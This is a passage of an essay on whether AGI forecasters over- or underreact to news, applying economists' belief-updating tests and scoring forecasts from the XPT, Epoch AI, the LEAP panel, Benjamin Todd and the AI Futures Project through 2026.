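To see how both can happen, suppose two people expect an AI model to score 40% on a test. One reads a paper that justifies a forecast of 60%, but overreacts and forecasts 70%. The other misses the paper and stays at 40%, so their average forecast is 55%. If the model scores 60%, the first person's forecast was 10 points too high, but the average was 5 points too low. The first person raised their forecast by 30 points when the paper justified 20. That reaction was 50% too strong, which is about what Bordalo and colleagues estimated for the professionals.

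This makes the AI Impacts averages harder to interpret, because the average forecast could move too little even if many people moved theirs too far. But the explanation depends on people seeing different news. Nearly every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT by October 2023, so if they overreacted to it, their average forecast could have moved too far as well.

Economists don't fully agree on the individual result either. Fuhrer examined individual answers from two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers, and found that people significantly underreact to new information.

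Nordhaus's version of the test doesn't require AGI to have arrived, so we can apply it to existing forecasts. The Metaculus date for weak AGI moved earlier at almost every reading between October 2021 and March 2023, which is the pattern he found. But a platform's median can also move in small steps because people are slow to log in, even if each person makes one excessively large change. Over a longer period, the changes in the same median look like an overreaction, because it went from 2032 to 2047 and back to 2032 in less than two years.

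### Changing your mind without becoming surer

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides the second test, which uses the probability p that a person gives to a yes-or-no event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the person is sure either way. For someone who reasons correctly, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. A person who keeps changing her mind by large amounts without becoming surer is probably reacting to noise.

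Ana gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 when asked in July 2022. Suppose she raised this to 30% in 2023, lowered it to 15% in 2025 and raised it to 40% in 2026:

| Chance of AGI by 2030 | Movement since the last forecast | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 40% | 0.0625 | 0.24 |

Her total movement is 0.125. Her uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.24, so the reduction is −0.15, and her movement exceeds it by 0.275.

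That is very weak evidence that Ana reasoned badly. Someone who starts at 10% and reasons perfectly can have up to a one in four chance of reaching 40% at some point. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for a starting probability of 10%, we can be 95% confident that someone is reasoning badly only if their total movement exceeds 1.64 by the time the answer is known. Even if AGI arrives by 2030 and Ana jumps from 40% to 100%, her total will be only 0.485. This cutoff is very cautious. Pooling many people's forecasts gives a stronger test, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend trusting it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 24 paths like Ana's.

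The 24 paths would also have to be independent, which is a serious problem for forecasts of AGI. Suppose five people start at 10%, each on a different question. One sees surprising news and goes to 30%, while the other four see no news and fall to 5%. The first has an excess of 0.16 and the others have −0.04 each, so the total is zero, as it should be. If all five had been forecasting AGI when ChatGPT came out, they might all have gone to 30% together. Each would show an excess, but we would have seen only one surprise, however many people we asked.

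The test can't use median dates without information about how uncertain the forecaster is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be a very likely one for someone who reasons correctly. A median that swings between 2030 and 2045 is alarming if the forecaster claims to know the date to within two years, but much less so if she spreads her probability over a century. Anyone who wants to test AI forecasters this way should ask them repeatedly for the chance of AGI by one fixed year.

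On other subjects, people seem to move their forecasts somewhat too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so the tendency seems to be partly a personal trait. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

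*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters who make a small change to their AGI date after every new model are therefore probably overreacting. Whether forecasters overreacted to ChatGPT depends on whether it was weak or strong evidence, which the vivid-result and learning views disagree about.

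### Forecasts made just before ChatGPT

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI's arrival yet, so the best available evidence comes from shorter-term forecasts that have resolved. If forecasters overreacted in 2023, their forecasts of AI progress should have been about right before ChatGPT and too high afterwards.

They were not right before. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) closed a month before ChatGPT's release, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on the AI results that occurred:

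| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the four outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The outcomes are not independent, because faster improvement in language models would raise all the scores together. An event given a 10% chance should also happen one time in ten. Still, both groups had clearly expected slower progress than occurred.

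The forecasters didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

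Individual participants didn't beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. The medians of their forecasts were much more accurate, but they didn't beat the program either. These results support the trend view slightly, although the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple methods.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress in 2023 than they had in 2022 were moving in the right direction, at least for test scores. Ideally, we would check whether they moved too far by scoring forecasts made in 2023. But the large sets of scored forecasts come from 2022 or from late 2024 onwards, so we can only check whether forecasters were too optimistic by late 2024.

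### Forecasts made since late 2024

If any group had overreacted to ChatGPT, we would expect it to be the 421 people whose forecasts Epoch AI reviewed. They made them around the end of 2024, mostly after hearing about the survey through a newsletter on AI or on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. They forecast these results for the end of 2025:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
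|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
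| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. The overestimate was on SWE-Bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the score from 55% to 71.7%. Some participants argued that scores usually climb quickly at that stage, which sounds like extrapolating from the latest result. But o3 had also raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the forecast for that test was almost exact. Some participants answered using the older scores, so the results are an imperfect test of how forecasters reacted to o3.

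Survey participants' revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8 times. They greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws on a broader range of experts, and its forecasts were lower. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving 5 of 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved only one, but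 together they had solved three different problems, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. Even so, the median expert had expected that score to take five years, which was a large error.

Benjamin Todd, a panel member, scored forecasts by several groups in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He thinks that someone who expected anything these heads promised within 6 months to take 6 to 18 months would have forecast well.

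His forecasts were higher than most people's but often still too low. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them 15 months before that deadline.

Even AI 2027, a scenario that people often accuse of exaggerating, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

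Todd has a stake in the answer, since he argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But several of the errors he reports are his own, and his main conclusion agrees with the panel's review of its programming forecasts. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. For test scores and revenue, though, I see little sign that people had become too optimistic in the years after ChatGPT.

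### Splitting the difference

Todd's forecasts were low partly because he tended to aim halfway between the slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, since he didn't know whether the faster one would last.

METR measures how long a task AI can complete. Suppose the length is now one hour. In 28 months it will reach 16 hours if it doubles every seven months, or 128 hours if it doubles every four. A forecast halfway between the two, counted in doublings, is about 45 hours. That will be just over a third of the actual length if the fast trend continues and almost three times the actual length if the slow one returns.

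Splitting the difference is therefore a sensible way to handle doubt, even though it is certain to look wrong later if either trend continues. It also makes errors on different questions go in the same direction. Todd's low forecasts for mathematics and programming rested largely on the same assumption about the pace of AI, so they don't count as several independent pieces of evidence that he was too cautious. The same is true of the other groups he scored.

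He does admit to a mistake that wasn't just bad luck. He gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again. If the slow trend, the fast trend and a still faster one are all possible, a forecast halfway between the first two is too low. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A low score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 4%, then to 8% and 16%, but he tended to add two points each time. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

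The LEAP experts seem to have stayed even closer to the old trend. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. AI could then manage 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling every seven months, the rate METR had originally reported. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which would require a doubling about every four months.

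This is close to the opposite of the extrapolation bias that economists found among investors and in the laboratory. People with that bias would have assumed that the latest, fastest pace would continue. These forecasters gave more weight to the older data, and their forecasts were too low because the recent pace turned out to be the better guide. If that pace had been a fluke, their caution would now look like good judgment.

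### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The clearest signs of sensitivity to news come from individuals who revise their dates often. Over 2025, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved to later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030. In 2026 they moved back. These are two authors' median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code:

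| | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Many other forecasters gave later dates in 2025, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one researcher did. He had thought there was a good chance of unusually fast progress that year, but it didn't happen, so he considered it much less likely that AI would automate AI research before 2028. He also saw a reasonable case for raising the chance of this happening by 2033, because the year's results supported METR's trend, but he gave that case less weight.

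He followed the rule that Ben had to follow in the earlier example. If he would have moved his date earlier after fast progress, he had to move it later when fast progress didn't come. Moving it earlier again the next year, when progress picked up, would be consistent with the rule.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, partly because of METR's fast trend, which looked even faster after METR revised its measurements. They also mentioned the rapidly growing revenue from AI coding tools, and that some company researchers they respected were still predicting even earlier dates.

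One of Kokotajlo's reasons was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because of the model. Task length must double about 1.6 times to go from one year to three, so on a steady trend with his new doubling time of four months, this change alone would move his date about six months earlier. He may well have been right, because he could see how much the model managed in practice, but this is the kind of reaction to one vivid result that critics have in mind.

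By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had two more ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that all three methods gave similar dates. This made them somewhat more confident, but Lifland's 80% range still ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All of these forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

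The largest change came less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 below 4%.

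The forecasters called METR's report the biggest single reason for their new forecast. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2028, meaning AI that a company would rather use alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most optimistic of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

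One of their methods works almost exactly like the odds calculation for Ana. Their model produces thousands of possible futures, and they kept only the ones where AI's effect on the pace of research matched METR's estimate for November. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the effect to be only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the effect was then growing more slowly than in most of the other futures. Simpler projections, most of which ignored any further speed-up from AI, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

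We would expect a forecaster to make a large revision after seeing a result she had given less than a 4% chance. But a result that unlikely may also mean that her model or the new measurement is wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, the result would have been much less surprising and the revision should have been smaller. Lifland and colleagues tried to find where their model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

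We can't tell from the economists' tests whether these authors are overreacting. The switch from pushing dates back in 2025 to bringing them forward in 2026 looks like too much sensitivity to news. The three moves in the same direction during 2026 look like the pattern Nordhaus found, in which forecasters took too many small steps. But these few authors work together, share a model and have made only a handful of revisions, so either pattern could be chance.

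### The panel near mid-century

The LEAP experts have seen the same news and reached very different conclusions. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. It asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did.

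The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' median to about 2057, assuming a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2065.

That is later than the median of 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI also includes physical work and should be harder. The people and questions differed, so this doesn't mean experts have become more cautious. But even after three more years of fast progress, not every group gives a date close to the present.

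Part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project exists because they forecast different milestones. An AI company could replace its researchers with AI long before anyone has a system that beats the best lawyers, accountants and managers at a reasonable price. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But the AI Futures Project also gave AI roughly even odds of outperforming top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That milestone is at least as hard as the panel's in most respects, so differences in wording can't explain the whole gap, which is more than 20 years.

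The panel does react to news, but much less. Members were asked again after nine months how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters, it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Across the panel, about three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

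A supporter of early dates would call this underreaction. AI keeps overtaking the panel's short-term forecasts within months, so the panel's long-term forecasts should move too. The experts could reply that they misjudged how quickly AI would improve on tests, but never based their AGI dates mainly on tests.

### Why good scores don't settle the matter

If AGI arrives in 2030, the researchers who moved their forecast from 2060 to 2047 in 2023 will have moved it too little, but this won't show that they had good reasons at the time. Much of the recent acceleration began with the reasoning models of late 2024. If nothing in ChatGPT or GPT-4 pointed to those models, it was partly luck that the 2023 forecasters moved in the right direction.

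Economists account for luck by testing forecasts over many years of booms and recessions. AI forecasters have had only one boom, and nearly every forecast depends on how long it lasts. However, to justify a shorter timeline in 2023, a forecaster only needed to think that researchers were more likely to find something useful because companies had far more money to spend on research. She didn't need to foresee reasoning models in particular.

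Accuracy in forecasting test scores is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. In the XPT, people's short-run accuracy had almost no connection with their views on long-term risks. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree largely about what the scores mean.

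RE-Bench problems have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves enormous amounts of existing code and many things going on at once. A model can therefore beat human experts on the test without being able to do their jobs. Because experts disagreed so much about how to interpret results like these, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 18 forecasters what they would conclude from them.

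Revenue is harder to dismiss, since customers pay for work they find useful. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected faster progress than almost anyone else, and revenue was still almost double what they predicted. But companies could earn far more than this from AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing most of them.

Forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do, because forecasts that are too slow are proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too fast. Imagine 100 milestones with perfect median dates spread over the next ten years. Half will arrive before their median date. After one year, every milestone that has arrived more than a year early counts as a forecast that was too slow, while a five-year forecast that will prove much too optimistic still looks fine. LEAP's 2030 forecast for programming and Todd's for mathematics are subject to this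 bias, because we noticed them when AI overtook them. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid it, and the record on those is more mixed. Epoch AI's forecasters were close on several tests.

A few questions about AGI itself will resolve fairly soon. One, in the XPT, is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
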